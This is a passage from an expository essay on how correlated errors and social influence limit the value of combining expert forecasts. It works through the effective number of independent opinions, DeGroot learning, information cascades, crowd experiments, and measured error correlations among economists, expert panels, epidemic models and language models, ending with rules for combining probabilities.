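More leaders help, as long as their errors are independent. With four leaders, each followed by 25 people, n\* rises from 4 to about 15. But if the four leaders' errors have a correlation of 0.8, perhaps because they developed their views together, n\* is only about 4.7. The next table repeats the calculation for other weights, with n\* still measured against a person who doesn't defer.

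| Weight on the leader | One leader | Four independent leaders | Four leaders with ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55 | 94 | 60 |
| 0.25 | 15 | 47 | 17 |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 15 | 4.7 |
| 0.75 | 1.8 | 7.1 | 2.1 |

If everyone puts a weight of w on the same leader's view, n\* cannot exceed 1/w², however many followers there are. Slight deference does little damage in a group of a hundred, but a weight of one tenth would cap n\* at 100 even in a group of thousands.

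Deferring makes sense for each follower because it halves their error variance, and it would make even more sense if the leader knew more than they did. But it still makes the group's average less accurate. If followers in a group of a hundred give the leader's estimate half the weight, the leader's estimate would have to be about 33 times as precise as a follower's for the average to be no worse than before.

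### Influence that builds up over time

People also influence each other repeatedly, and the leader may listen to the followers. In the standard model of this, which the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974, everyone replaces their opinion in each round with a weighted average of the opinions they listen to, often including their own. If everyone listens to everyone else, directly or through others, and the opinions don't cycle forever, the group converges on one opinion. That opinion is a weighted average of the initial ones, and each person's weight in it is their influence. A person's influence is the sum of everyone's influence, each multiplied by the weight they give that person's opinion, so people are influential if influential people listen to them.

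Suppose that in every round each of 100 people averages their own opinion with that of one well-known expert, while the expert averages their own opinion with the mean of the hundred. Although the expert gives the crowd as much weight as the crowd gives the expert, the expert's initial opinion ends up with an influence of 1/2, and each of the others gets 1/200. If the initial errors are independent and equally large, n\* measured against the initial opinions is 1 divided by the sum of the squared influences, which is about 4, as in the one-leader model. All 101 people now hold the same opinion, so asking all of them would reveal no more than asking one.

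Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, worked out when a growing crowd of this kind converges on the truth. They assume that the initial opinions are independent and correct on average. The crowd then becomes accurate if and only if the influence of its most influential member shrinks toward zero as the crowd grows. The example fails this condition because the expert keeps half the influence however large the crowd gets. If attention is always mutual and everyone splits theirs equally among their contacts, a person's influence is proportional to their number of contacts. In that case, the crowd fails to become accurate only if someone's contacts remain a substantial share of all the connections as it grows.

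Golub and Jackson also show that a small group can have the same effect as a single leader. If a group of limited size receives at least some fixed share of everyone's attention, even indirectly, the crowd does not converge on the truth however large it becomes. This result is about crowds that grow without limit, however, and having such a group isn't always serious. If ten people with independent errors share half of all the influence equally, the ceiling on n\* is 40. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the ceiling falls to about 4.9.

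The assumption that initial opinions are independent matters more for surveys of experts. A network in which everybody has equal influence preserves the information in the initial opinions but can't add any. If shared evidence had already made the errors in those opinions correlate at 0.3, n\* could not exceed 3.3, even with no leaders.

Many people also start with no opinion. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016) extends DeGroot's model to this case. People without a view take one from the informed people nearest to them in the network, so an initial opinion has more influence if it reaches more of the network first. A network that would use everyone's information in the original model may use only a fraction of it in this one. If only five people start with an opinion and each opinion reaches a fifth of the crowd first, n\* is 5, however large the crowd is. If one opinion reaches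 60% and the others 10% each, n\* is 2.5.

### Hearing the same thing twice

DeGroot's model assumes that people don't notice repetition. When a colleague's opinion changes, part of the change may be their own earlier opinion coming back to them, and they count it as new evidence. Correcting for this can be hard even in a tiny group. Suppose one person says 100, and three colleagues who would each have said 20 hear this and instead report 60, the average of the two numbers. A listener who averages the four reports gets 70, while the four original opinions average 40. The listener could recover the original opinions by doubling each colleague's 60 and subtracting 100, but only if they knew how the colleagues had arrived at their numbers. Without that correction, the first speaker's opinion gets 62.5% of the weight, and the average is only as reliable as an average of about 2.3 independent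 opinions.

Laboratory evidence suggests that people often struggle to evaluate repeated observations or indirect information whose origin is uncertain. Golub and Jackson cite experiments by Syngjoo Choi, Douglas Gale and Shachar Kariv in which participants communicated in networks of three. They updated their beliefs fairly well in some circumstances, but less well when faced with these kinds of information. A field of several thousand researchers, with conferences and social media, offers far more opportunities for repetition than a group of three.

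### When ignoring one's own evidence is rational

People in an information cascade copy others without making this mistake, because they have good reasons to ignore their own evidence. Golub and Jackson contrast their model with the herding models that Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published in 1992. In the simplest of these models, people choose one after another, and each sees what earlier people chose but not why.

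Suppose people take turns declaring a technology safe or dangerous, and the two are equally likely at the outset. Each person has a private clue that is right two times out of three. The first person follows their clue. So does the second, if we assume that people go with their own clue when the evidence is evenly balanced. If both say "safe", the third person can work out that both had clues pointing to safe. One clue pointing to danger can't outweigh two, so the third person says "safe" whatever their own clue. The fourth person learns nothing from the third's answer, so they say "safe" for the same reason, as does everyone after them.

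In this example, a cascade settles on the wrong answer one time in five, no matter how many people join it, and on average fewer than four people's clues affect the result. If a hundred people had written down their clues separately, the majority would have been wrong less than one time in a thousand.

In the cascade, the third person weighs the first two clues correctly, and nobody counts a clue twice. But people's own views disappear entirely from their answers once the cascade starts, whereas in the leader model a follower's own view still makes up half of their answer. Cascades also depend on people seeing only a coarse choice. If the third person had given a probability, it would have been 89% safe with a favourable clue and 67% with an unfavourable one, and everyone else could have inferred which clue it was. A survey that asks for percentages is therefore less exposed to cascades than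 a public letter that people either sign or don't, but asking for percentages doesn't protect it against deference.

### What happens when people see each other's estimates

Experimenters have tested the effects of social influence by showing people one another's answers to questions with known solutions. The two best-known studies seem to contradict each other. One reports that social influence undermines the wisdom of crowds, and the other reports that influence can improve it.

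In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students at ETH Zurich, in 12 sessions of 12 people, six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as the number of murders in 2006. The students gave five successive estimates for each question. Between rounds, they saw the average of all 12 estimates for two of the questions, every individual estimate for another two, and nothing about the others' answers for the last two. They earned more money the closer their estimates were to the truth, and nothing for agreeing with each other.

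Seeing other people's estimates made participants' own estimates much more similar, and the error of the group's combined estimate fell slightly. The harm Lorenz and colleagues describe is that the truth ended up nearer the edge of the group's range of estimates, or outside it. To measure this, they counted how many estimates in each group lay above the truth and how many below, and took the smaller number. A score of 6 means the truth is right in the middle, and 0 means everyone is too high or everyone is too low. Social influence lowered the score by about 1, because the estimates converged without their center moving much closer to the truth. The participants also became more confident. Someone relying on such a group for advice would see close agreement and high confidence, and would probably trust it more than before.

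The individual students' answers did move closer to the truth on average. The average squared error of a group's members equals the squared error of their mean plus the variance of their answers, and here the variance fell a lot while the squared error of the mean hardly changed.

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, recruited groups of 40 people online and asked them to estimate things like the calories in a meal, the number of sweets in a jar or the percentage of a crowd wearing hats. Participants answered once on their own and then revised twice, each time after seeing the average answer of their contacts. In 13 groups, everyone had four contacts. In another 13, one central person was connected to everyone else, and the others were connected only to that person. Control groups could revise their answers without seeing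 anyone else's.

When everyone had four contacts, the average error of the group's mean fell from 0.70 to 0.62 standard deviations of the initial answers. The error fell in 12 of the 13 groups. Answers within a group also became much less diverse, with their spread shrinking from 0.96 to 0.55.

These figures allow only a rough estimate of n\*, because squaring averages is not quite the same as averaging squares. Before anyone saw another person's answer, the average squared error of an individual was about 0.96² + 0.70² = 1.41, and that of the group's mean was about 0.49. Dividing the first by the second gives an n\* of 2.9. The average of forty strangers who had never communicated was therefore about as accurate as the average of three independent people, presumably because the same pictures misled most of them in the same direction. After two rounds of influence, n\* fell to 0.69 / 0.38,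 or 1.8, even though the group's estimate became more accurate.

Averaging can't remove a shared error, so something else must have reduced it. Becker and colleagues found that people whose first answers were further from the truth tended to revise them more. In DeGroot's model, people who hold on to their own opinions gain influence. If one of two people keeps 80% of their own view in each round and the other keeps 40%, the first ends up with three-quarters of the influence. When the people who revise less are also more accurate, social influence can bring the group's estimate closer to the truth by giving their views more weight.

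This doesn't work when one person has most of the influence for some other reason. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) concludes that the accuracy of a centralised group depends only on the accuracy of the people at its centre. Those groups are the closest laboratory equivalent of the hundred people following one leader.

The two studies' findings differ less than their titles suggest. In both, people with fairly equal influence moved closer together, individuals became more accurate and the group's estimate did not get worse. Lorenz and colleagues emphasised what an outside observer loses when answers converge, while the other team emphasised the improvement in the mean. Some guesses in Lorenz and colleagues' study were also far too high. When students estimated Switzerland's population density, which was 184 people per square kilometre, their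 first answers had an arithmetic mean of 2,644 but a geometric mean of 132. Typical answers were too low, and the students were shown the arithmetic mean, which pulled those answers upward. Lorenz and colleagues say that this explains the slight improvement in the group's error, and that other questions might have had a different effect. *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020) argues more broadly that studies in this area conflict because researchers expect social influence to be either always helpful or always harmful.

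Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, tried to explain the conflicting results by reanalysing four experiments with 2,885 participants in 99 groups. They represented a centralised group with the one-leader model, which puts a weight of ω on one randomly chosen person and the rest on the plain average. They found that concentrated influence tended to make groups less accurate when the first estimates roughly followed a bell curve, and more accurate when a few estimates were enormously too high. Those few estimates pulled the plain average far too high, so giving extra weight to one random person improved it, since that person was unlikely to have made one of them.

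Survey organisers can get this benefit without a leader by using a median or averaging log-odds, which protects an estimate from a few extreme answers and keeps everyone's influence nearly equal. The improvement that Becker and colleagues found would be harder to reproduce in a survey about catastrophe, because it relied on the more accurate people being less willing to change their minds. People estimating sweets in a jar may have some sense of how good their guess is, but nobody has had feedback on earlier estimates of human extinction, so the people who don't change their estimates could be the most confident rather than the most accurate.

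## How correlated are experts whose forecasts can be checked?

Economists forecast the US economy repeatedly, and researchers can soon check each forecast against what happened. With enough forecasts, they can measure ρ instead of assuming it. They have done so for economists, technical specialists, epidemic models and, more recently, language models. Most of these studies measure the correlation between errors, but a few measure only the correlation between opinions, which can be high just because the opinions all track the truth.

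### Economists in a quarterly survey

The US Survey of Professional Forecasters has collected economists' forecasts every quarter since 1968. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia took it over in 1990, and about 40 people have taken part in each round since then. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, studied its one- to four-quarter-ahead forecasts of output growth and inflation up to the middle of 2023. They compared each forecast with the official figure, so their correlations are between forecast errors.

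They measured how quickly averaging reduces the error. For each quarter they drew a group of k forecasters at random and averaged the group's errors. They then squared those averages and took the mean over all quarters to get the mean squared error for groups of that size. They repeated the draw 30,000 times for each k and averaged the results. Drawing a new group every quarter let them use everyone's forecasts, although the typical participant stayed for only 15 quarters. Finally, they chose the values of σ² and ρ that brought the formula for the variance of an average, σ²[1 + (k − 1)ρ] / k, closest to the measured errors.

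The table gives their estimates of ρ with standard errors. The last column is 1/ρ, which the study does not report.

| Forecast | Quarters ahead | Error correlation (ρ) | Ceiling on n\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 1 | 0.80 (± 0.04) | 1.25 |
| Growth | 2 | 0.84 (± 0.03) | 1.19 |
| Growth | 3 | 0.84 (± 0.03) | 1.19 |
| Growth | 4 | 0.83 (± 0.03) | 1.20 |
| Inflation | 1 | 0.58 (± 0.08) | 1.72 |
| Inflation | 2 | 0.64 (± 0.07) | 1.55 |
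| Inflation | 3 | 0.65 (± 0.07) | 1.54 |
| Inflation | 4 | 0.63 (± 0.07) | 1.59 |

An unlimited number of economists of this kind would be equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters of growth, or 1.5 to 1.7 of inflation. The actual 40 are already almost at those limits.

One quarter ahead, a single economist's forecast of annualised growth typically missed by 4.3 percentage points (the square root of the estimated σ², 18.6). By the formula, the average of an unlimited number of economists would still typically miss by 3.9 points, because averaging doesn't remove the error they share. Averaging would help proportionally more for inflation, cutting the typical miss from 1.9 points to 1.5.

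Diebold and colleagues attribute the difference to how much economists disagree about method. Simple statistical rules are hard to beat for short-term growth, so forecasters make similar predictions. Inflation is harder to model, and forecasters try a wider range of approaches. They also suggest that growth is almost unpredictable three or more quarters ahead. In that case, much of each forecaster's error comes from the unpredictable part of growth, which is the same for everyone.

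### Why the formula fits so well

The formula matches the measured errors almost perfectly, but this isn't strong evidence that every pair of economists has the same error correlation. Diebold and colleagues prove that the formula holds for randomly chosen groups whatever the true pattern of correlations, as long as errors average zero and their variances and covariances are stable over time. The ρ in the formula is then the average error covariance over all pairs of forecasters divided by the average error variance.

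This is because each person appears in the same number of possible groups of k people, and each pair appears in as many groups as any other pair. The average over all groups therefore depends only on the average variance and the average covariance.

In an invented example, forecasters A and B each have an error variance of 1, and C has a variance of 4. The covariance of A and B is 0.8, and C's errors are unrelated to theirs. The average of A and B has a variance of 0.9, while the average of A and C, or of B and C, has a variance of 1.25, so the mean over the three pairs is 1.13. The average variance of the three forecasters is 2 and their average covariance is 0.8/3, or 0.27, so ρ is 0.13. The formula gives the same mean, 2 × (1 + 0.13) / 2 = 1.13, even though no two of these forecasters have a correlation of 0.13.

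A survey organiser who draws respondents at random from a population of experts can therefore use the formula for n\* without knowing which experts resemble each other. The formula doesn't apply to a hand-picked group, which might do much better or worse than a random one. In the example, an organiser who knew the covariances would choose A and B.

The economists' errors are not equicorrelated. Diebold and colleagues mention formal tests that reject the assumption for both growth and inflation. They also looked at ten forecasters who answered every quarter from 2010 to 2019. For growth, every covariance was within 10% of the median, so equicorrelation was a decent approximation. For inflation, the variances and covariances differed much more.

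### Do five to ten forecasters suffice?

Diebold and colleagues conclude that 5 to 10 representative forecasters provide most of the gain from averaging, and that the survey might need fewer respondents than it has. This is right for economists, but "5 to 10" doesn't indicate how correlated they are. In the formula, for any correlation below 1, an average of k forecasts achieves a fraction 1 − 1/k of the largest possible reduction in squared error. That is 80% with five forecasters and 90% with ten.

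The more correlated forecasters' errors are, the less adding forecasters improves their average forecast. If the errors were independent, going from 10 forecasters to 40 would cut the mean squared error of the average by three-quarters. With a correlation of 0.8, as for growth, it cuts the error by about 2%, and with a correlation of 0.63, as for inflation four quarters ahead, by about 4%.

The same point applies to Metaculus, a public forecasting website where anyone can submit probabilities and the site publishes a median weighted toward recent forecasts. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. Across 626 yes-or-no questions with horizons under a year, the median's Brier score early in a question's life was about 0.012 lower for each doubling of forecasters.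 The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.026 to a rise of 0.002, so there may have been no effect.

Popular questions might also be easier or harder than obscure ones, so it is fairer to follow the same questions as more people join. On 163 questions, the score fell from 0.236 with two forecasters to 0.197 with eight and 0.179 with 32. On 30 of the more popular questions, it fell from 0.198 with eight to 0.173 with 90. These drops probably overstate the benefit of adding forecasters, because the later forecasters had also seen more news.

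Most of the improvement comes early, as it would even if the forecasters were independent. The score at which the improvement stops is more informative, but it reflects both shared error and unpredictability. The spread of individual forecasts on these questions barely changed between 4 and 32 forecasters, which suggests that people weren't simply copying the median, though they could still have made the same errors.

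### Technical experts in Delft

Economists share official statistics and a profession, so their correlations could be unusually high. Delft University of Technology has records of panels on a much wider range of subjects, including space debris, groundwater, water pollution and office rents. Each panel estimated unknown quantities needed for a decision, and also answered questions with known answers so that researchers could score its members.

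In *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, Kallen and Cooke (2002) used the scored questions to measure how often experts erred in the same direction. For each question, an expert got a 1 if their median estimate was above the true value and a −1 if it was below. The correlation between two experts' lists of 1s and −1s reflects the direction of their errors but not the size.

Their main example is a panel of eight experts on atmospheric dispersion, who answered 23 questions with known answers. All 28 pairs of experts had positive correlations, ranging from 0.23 to 0.76 and averaging about 0.55. Every expert answered too low on eight of the questions and too high on two. If each expert had kept the same overall tendency to be high or low but erred independently of the others, all eight would have erred in the same direction on fewer than one of the 23 questions, on average.

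In the other worked example, five investment managers forecast office rents in Dutch cities, and the directions of their errors (too high or too low) had an average correlation of 0.32. Correlations between directions tend to be smaller than correlations between the errors themselves. If the errors followed bell curves centred on the truth, the dispersion experts' correlation of 0.55 between directions would mean a correlation of about 0.76 between errors, and the managers' 0.32 would mean about 0.48. The eight dispersion experts would then be equivalent to about 1.3 independent experts, and the five managers to about 1.7. Using the uncorrected correlations instead gives 1.6 and 2.2. All four values of n\* are calculated from the correlations, and the bell-curve assumption is only rough, because the dispersion experts were too low about two-thirds of the time.

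Kallen and Cooke also tested whether the experts on each panel could have been independent. They compared how often each combination of highs and lows occurred with how often it would occur among independent experts. They rejected independence in about half the panels, which they thought was weaker evidence of dependence than many people would have expected.

The other half of the panels may not have been independent either. In the study's table, the test rejected independence in 10 of the 11 panels with at least 19 scored questions, but in only 2 of the 15 with fewer. Eight experts can produce 256 combinations of highs and lows, so eight or ten questions can hardly show which combinations are unusually common. Kallen and Cooke noticed this relationship and called for more sensitive measures. The investment managers were the only panel with at least 19 questions in which the test did not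 detect dependence, although their average correlation of 0.32 would be enough to limit n\* to about 3.

Accounting for dependence between experts doesn't always improve a forecast. Kallen and Cooke tried combining the experts' probability distributions with a method that accounts for their average correlation. In both examples, the resulting ranges were much narrower than those from equal weighting and matched the true values worse, possibly because the method treats every pair of experts as equally dependent, which the dispersion experts clearly weren't.

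Wilson (2017), in *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts*, examined all the studies in the Delft database and found that correlations between different experts were more common than correlations between one expert's own judgments. In the studies where experts were correlated with each other, methods that modelled this correlation produced better forecasts than methods that assumed independence. The problem in the earlier examples was therefore probably the particular method used, rather than the attempt to allow for dependence.

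### Epidemic models with the same data

Computer models are a useful comparison because their builders have to disclose their data and methods. During the COVID-19 pandemic, dozens of research groups sent forecasts to the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which combined them for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, Dudley and Eisenberg (2025) correlated the errors of selected models that forecast weekly cases between July 2020 and December 2022.

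The average correlation between models was about 0.60, so together they count as at most 1.7 independent models. Sorting the models into three clusters gave an average correlation of 0.82 within a cluster, with some pairs above 0.95. Correlations between clusters were much weaker, and a few were negative. These figures are approximate, partly because different pairs of models overlapped in different periods of the pandemic.

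The hub's results for deaths provide an independent check. From April 2020 to November 2021, the median model's average error was 87% of a naive forecast's, which assumed that the latest figure would continue. For the combined forecast of all 28 models, it was 66%. If average errors scale like standard deviations, the combined forecast was as good as about (0.87 / 0.66)² = 1.7 independent models of median quality. The best single model, at 67%, was almost as good as the combined forecast.

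Dudley and Eisenberg attribute the correlation to shared data and methods. Nearly all the models relied on reported cases, hospitalisations and deaths, and only a few groups added other data, such as people's movements or virus levels in wastewater. A fault in case reporting would therefore distort the forecasts of almost every model. Most models also used one of a few basic mathematical approaches, or a mixture of them, and a shared equation links forecasts in the same way that a shared argument links experts' opinions. Research groups had little reason to make their models different, since the hub mostly rewarded the accuracy of individual models. Dudley and Eisenberg contrast this with weather and climate forecasting, where people who combine models deliberately look for ones that fail in different ways.

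### Language models as forecasters and judges

Language models are trained on much of the same text. Researchers can ask them thousands of questions cheaply, so there is now more data on their errors than on those of most human experts. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three 2024 models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for probabilities on 568 resolved Metaculus questions. The correlations between the models' errors were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74 for the three pairs, an average of 0.77.

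Spiro says the three models have an effective size of about 1.3, but that is the ceiling for an unlimited number of such models. The formula gives 1.2 for three. Some models' training data may have included the answers, but the average correlation was 0.78 after he excluded questions where this seemed likely. He cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for members of human crowds. The economists and the dispersion experts had much higher correlations, so people and models may differ less than his comparison suggests.

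Adding language models to a human panel could be less useful than it sounds. Before ChatGPT appeared, the Metaculus crowd's forecasts were too high on some subjects and too low on others. Spiro found much the same pattern in the models' errors, with a correlation of 0.87, though this is based on only five subject categories and isn't quite statistically significant. The resemblance disappeared on later questions, but there were only 60. If the earlier pattern is real, the models probably learned human biases from human writing, and a survey that added their answers to people's would count some errors twice.

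*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) looks at newer models on questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament. It reports that the strongest general-purpose models gave tightly correlated predictions, while predictions from xAI's Grok 4 and a specially trained model were less correlated with the others. These correlations are between predictions, so they don't show how much of the agreement is shared error.

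Researchers can avoid this difficulty by looking only at questions that models get wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models tended to agree more when they were wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a multiple-choice question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting could not be used to identify which one.

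Developers also use language models as judges, to decide which of two AI-written answers is better. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared judges' decisions with trusted labels. They created their main group of ten judges by running each of five small, freely downloadable models with two sets of instructions. On 1,133 pairs of answers, the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten were worth 3.5 independent judges. They then compared several groups of judges on the same 400 pairs.

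| Judges | Number | Average accuracy | Error correlation | n\* | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small models, two sets of instructions each | 10 | 63% | 0.18 | 3.8 | 60% |
| Three Gemini models | 3 | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93% |
| Six leading models and five small ones | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 92% |

The three judges in the third row come from different companies and were released in 2026, but their errors are the most strongly correlated. They also have the lowest n\* and the most accurate majority vote. Three judges worth 1.4 excellent ones are better than ten worth 3.8 poor ones. (The small models' vote looks worse than it might because the study counts ties as wrong, and they tied on 13% of pairs.)

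A falling average correlation can also make a group look better while it becomes less reliable. Hossain and colleagues changed the labels on some pairs to simulate a cluster of judges with the same weakness all choosing the wrong answer. As they relabelled more pairs, the measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and n\* rose from 3.4 to 6.0, but the majority was wrong more often.

### From quarterly forecasts to one-off catastrophes

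The right correlation to use for a survey about extinction could be lower or higher than the values from these studies, such as 0.6 or 0.8.

The studies may give values that are too high because they measure errors against outcomes, which include surprises that nobody could have foreseen. When the pandemic made US output collapse in the spring of 2020, everyone who had forecast growth a few quarters earlier was wrong in the same direction. A better target for a catastrophe estimate is the ideal judge's answer, which leaves such surprises out. Suppose that a fraction u of each forecaster's average squared error comes from unforeseeable surprises, unrelated to the forecaster's other errors. The correlation of the remaining errors is then

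(ρ − u) / (1 − u)

If ρ is 0.8 and u is 0.6, this is 0.5. If u is 0.75, it is only 0.2, which raises the ceiling on n\* from 1.25 to 5. The economists' high correlations for growth could be mostly due to bad luck, but the data don't show how much bad luck contributed.

The Metaculus crowd had a Brier score of 0.084 on the questions that Spiro used, about half the language models' average of 0.175. Even if the crowd's entire error was unforeseeable, the models' remaining errors would have a correlation of at least about 0.5. This limit would be lower if the crowd had news that the models lacked. At least part of the models' correlation probably comes from shared, avoidable mistakes.

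Estimates of catastrophe risk may also have a lower ρ just because they vary much more than economists' forecasts, but that wouldn't make their shared error any smaller.

However, an ordinary correlation misses any error that is the same on every question. It measures whether two people's errors rise and fall together around their averages, so if both are always too high by the same amount, that part of their error doesn't count. All three of Spiro's models overestimated how often things would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and the dispersion experts' estimates were usually too low. Diebold and colleagues assume that errors average zero, which is reasonable for economists, who can see from past results whether they lean one way and adjust. Someone who always overestimates or always underestimates the risk of extinction never gets that correction. A tendency shared by everyone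 who works on such risks could be the largest part of their error and still not show up in any correlation calculated on ordinary questions.

Feedback also helps forecasters discover that a method doesn't work. An economist whose model fails for several quarters has a reason to try a different one, but a flawed argument about AI or engineered pandemics can remain popular for decades without such a test. The economists forecast no more than a year ahead, whereas questions about extinction often run to 2100.

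Correlations may also differ in unusual times. Diebold and colleagues suggest that economists' ρ might rise in downturns and propose studying this, but they haven't measured it. Their estimates average over more than fifty years, most of them fairly normal. Epidemic modellers had new case numbers every week to correct their forecasts. Forecasters of an unprecedented catastrophe would have neither normal years to learn from nor weekly data to correct them, and a mistaken assumption they all shared would last longest under those conditions.

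## How does overlap change the combined probability of an event?

Dependence limits the precision of an average of numerical forecasts. With probabilities, it also affects whether the average is the right number to report. Suppose five experts all think an event has a 50% chance, and then each finds evidence that moves them to 60%. Their average is 60%, which is the right answer if they all found the same evidence. If they found separate evidence, someone who knew all of it should be much more confident. Going from 50% to 60% raises the odds from 1 to 1.5, so each expert's evidence must be 1.5 times as likely if the event will happen as if it won't. Five separate pieces of that strength raise the odds to 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, which is a probability of about 88%.

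The experts give the same five answers in both cases, so the answers alone don't determine which probability is right. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) illustrates this with a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws a coin at random, and two forecasters each see it land heads once. Both correctly put the chance that it is the two-headed coin at 2/3. If they watched the same flip, the combined probability is also 2/3, but if they watched different flips, it is 4/5.

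Extremizing means moving the average of the experts' probabilities further from the starting probability because the experts hold separate evidence. The more their evidence overlaps, the less the average should be moved.

### A rule for partly shared evidence

Kahn (2004), in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, derives a rule for groups between these two extremes. It starts from a common prior, the probability everyone would give before seeing the evidence. An expert's movement is their log-odds minus the prior's log-odds. Kahn assumes that the experts are equally well informed and are calibrated, so that, for example, events to which they give 60% happen 60% of the time. Each expert's movement then equals the log-likelihood ratio of their evidence, which is the logarithm of how many times likelier that evidence is if the event happens than if it doesn't.

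Assume that these movements follow a bell curve with a mean of m when the event happens and −m when it doesn't, and a variance of v in both cases. The ratio of the two curves' heights at a movement of x is e^(2mx/v), so a decision maker who learns that an expert moved by x should shift their own log-odds by 2mx/v. With only one calibrated expert, the decision maker should adopt that expert's probability, which means shifting by x, so v must equal 2m.

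The average movement of n such experts has the same two means, m and −m, but its variance is v/n\*. The decision maker should therefore shift by 2m/(v/n\*) times the average movement, and because v = 2m, this is n\* times the average movement:

combined log-odds = prior log-odds + n\* × average movement

The differences between the experts' answers don't affect the combined probability, because a given pattern of disagreement around the average is equally likely whether or not the event happens.

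For the five experts who moved from 50% to 60%, the prior log-odds are 0 and the average movement is 0.405. If ρ = 0.5, n\* is 1.67, the combined log-odds are 0.68 and the combined probability is about 66%. Adding more experts like them, all saying 60%, could not raise it above about 69%.

In this rule, ρ is the correlation between experts' movements among cases with the same outcome. If all observations are equally informative, ρ again equals the fraction of evidence that two experts share. Evidence that happens to mislead everyone therefore counts as shared error, even if they all weighed it perfectly. Correlations between errors in inflation forecasts, or between errors measured against the ideal judge, are different quantities, so their values can't be used directly in the rule.

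Kahn simulated groups of up to ten experts who fitted his rule's assumptions. Treating the experts as independent worked as well as his rule when they were independent, but the accuracy of this method fell steeply as the correlation and the number of experts increased. Averaging their probabilities did much worse than the rule at low correlations and about as well as the rule at a correlation of 0.5.

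The 66% is a compromise between situations that the decision maker can't tell apart. With ρ = 0.5, each of the five experts has as much shared evidence as private evidence. If the shared evidence is neutral, private evidence moved each expert from 50% to 60%, and their combined evidence supports 88%. If the shared evidence moved them all to 60% and their private evidence is neutral, the combined probability is 60%. If the shared evidence alone supports 65%, each expert's private evidence must have lowered their estimate to 60%. Counting the shared evidence once and adding all five experts' private evidence then gives 39%, even though every expert said 60%.

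A decision maker could do better by learning the experts' reasons. In *Tell Me Why*, Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues (2025) model experts who report one after another. When earlier experts explain their beliefs, later ones can identify the evidence the group already has and avoid counting it twice.

### When everyone says 5%

Under this rule, the combined probability can be far from a low probability that everyone agrees on. Suppose everyone in a group says 5% and n\* = 2. If their common prior was 1%, their evidence multiplied the odds by 5.2, and applying that factor twice gives about 22%. If their common prior was 10%, their evidence roughly halved the odds, and applying it twice gives about 2.4%. The next table repeats the calculation for other illustrative priors and values of n\*.

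| Common prior | n\* = 1 | n\* = 1.5 | n\* = 2 | n\* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 28% | 73% | 99% |
| 1% | 5% | 11% | 22% | 59% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 5% | 3.5% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 5% | 1.2% | 0.3% | 0.01% |

Whether the combined probability is above or below the experts' average depends on the prior. If everyone started at 0.1% and now says 5%, the combined probability should be higher than 5%, because several people with partly separate evidence all found strong reasons to worry. If everyone started at 50%, it should be lower than 5%. The prior matters more as n\* grows, so the average of a group with very diverse evidence is the hardest to interpret without knowing where its members started.

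The prior is also the hardest of these numbers to establish for an unprecedented catastrophe, because there is no observed frequency to start from. *Partial Information Framework* (2015), a later paper on Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar's approach, describes the prior as the basic information known to all forecasters and notes that essentially any probability model for combining forecasts has to specify one.

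That description helps with the case where everyone reached 5% from the same arguments. They all know those arguments, so 5% is itself the shared starting point. Nobody has moved from it, so the combined probability stays at 5% whatever n\* is. Starting from the 1% that people might have given before they heard the arguments also gives 5%, because experts with identical evidence have an n\* of 1. Starting from 1% and using an n\* of 2 would wrongly count the same arguments twice and give 22%.

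### Inferring overlap from the forecasts

Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar built a model that can estimate the overlap from the answers to a single question. In the model, everything that determines whether an event happens is a pool of many small pieces of information, some in favour and some against, and the event happens if those in favour outweigh those against. Each forecaster sees the total of some part of the pool and gives the correct probability based on it. Someone who sees none of the pool says 50%, and someone who sees all of it says 0% or 100%.

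In the symmetric version, every forecaster uses a fraction δ of the pool, and any two of them have a proportion λ of that information in common. The calculation uses probits, which are similar to log-odds and convert each probability into a point on the standard bell curve. To combine n forecasts, average their probits and multiply the result by

γ√(1 − δ) / √(1 − γδ), where γ = n / [1 + (n − 1)λ]

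Here γ is given by the formula for n\*, with the overlap λ in place of ρ. The square roots make the adjustment larger when the forecasters have seen more of the pool. If five forecasters each say 60% and λ = 0.5, the combined probability is 67% when each has seen a tenth of the pool and 69% when each has seen three-tenths. Both are close to the 66% from the log-odds rule.

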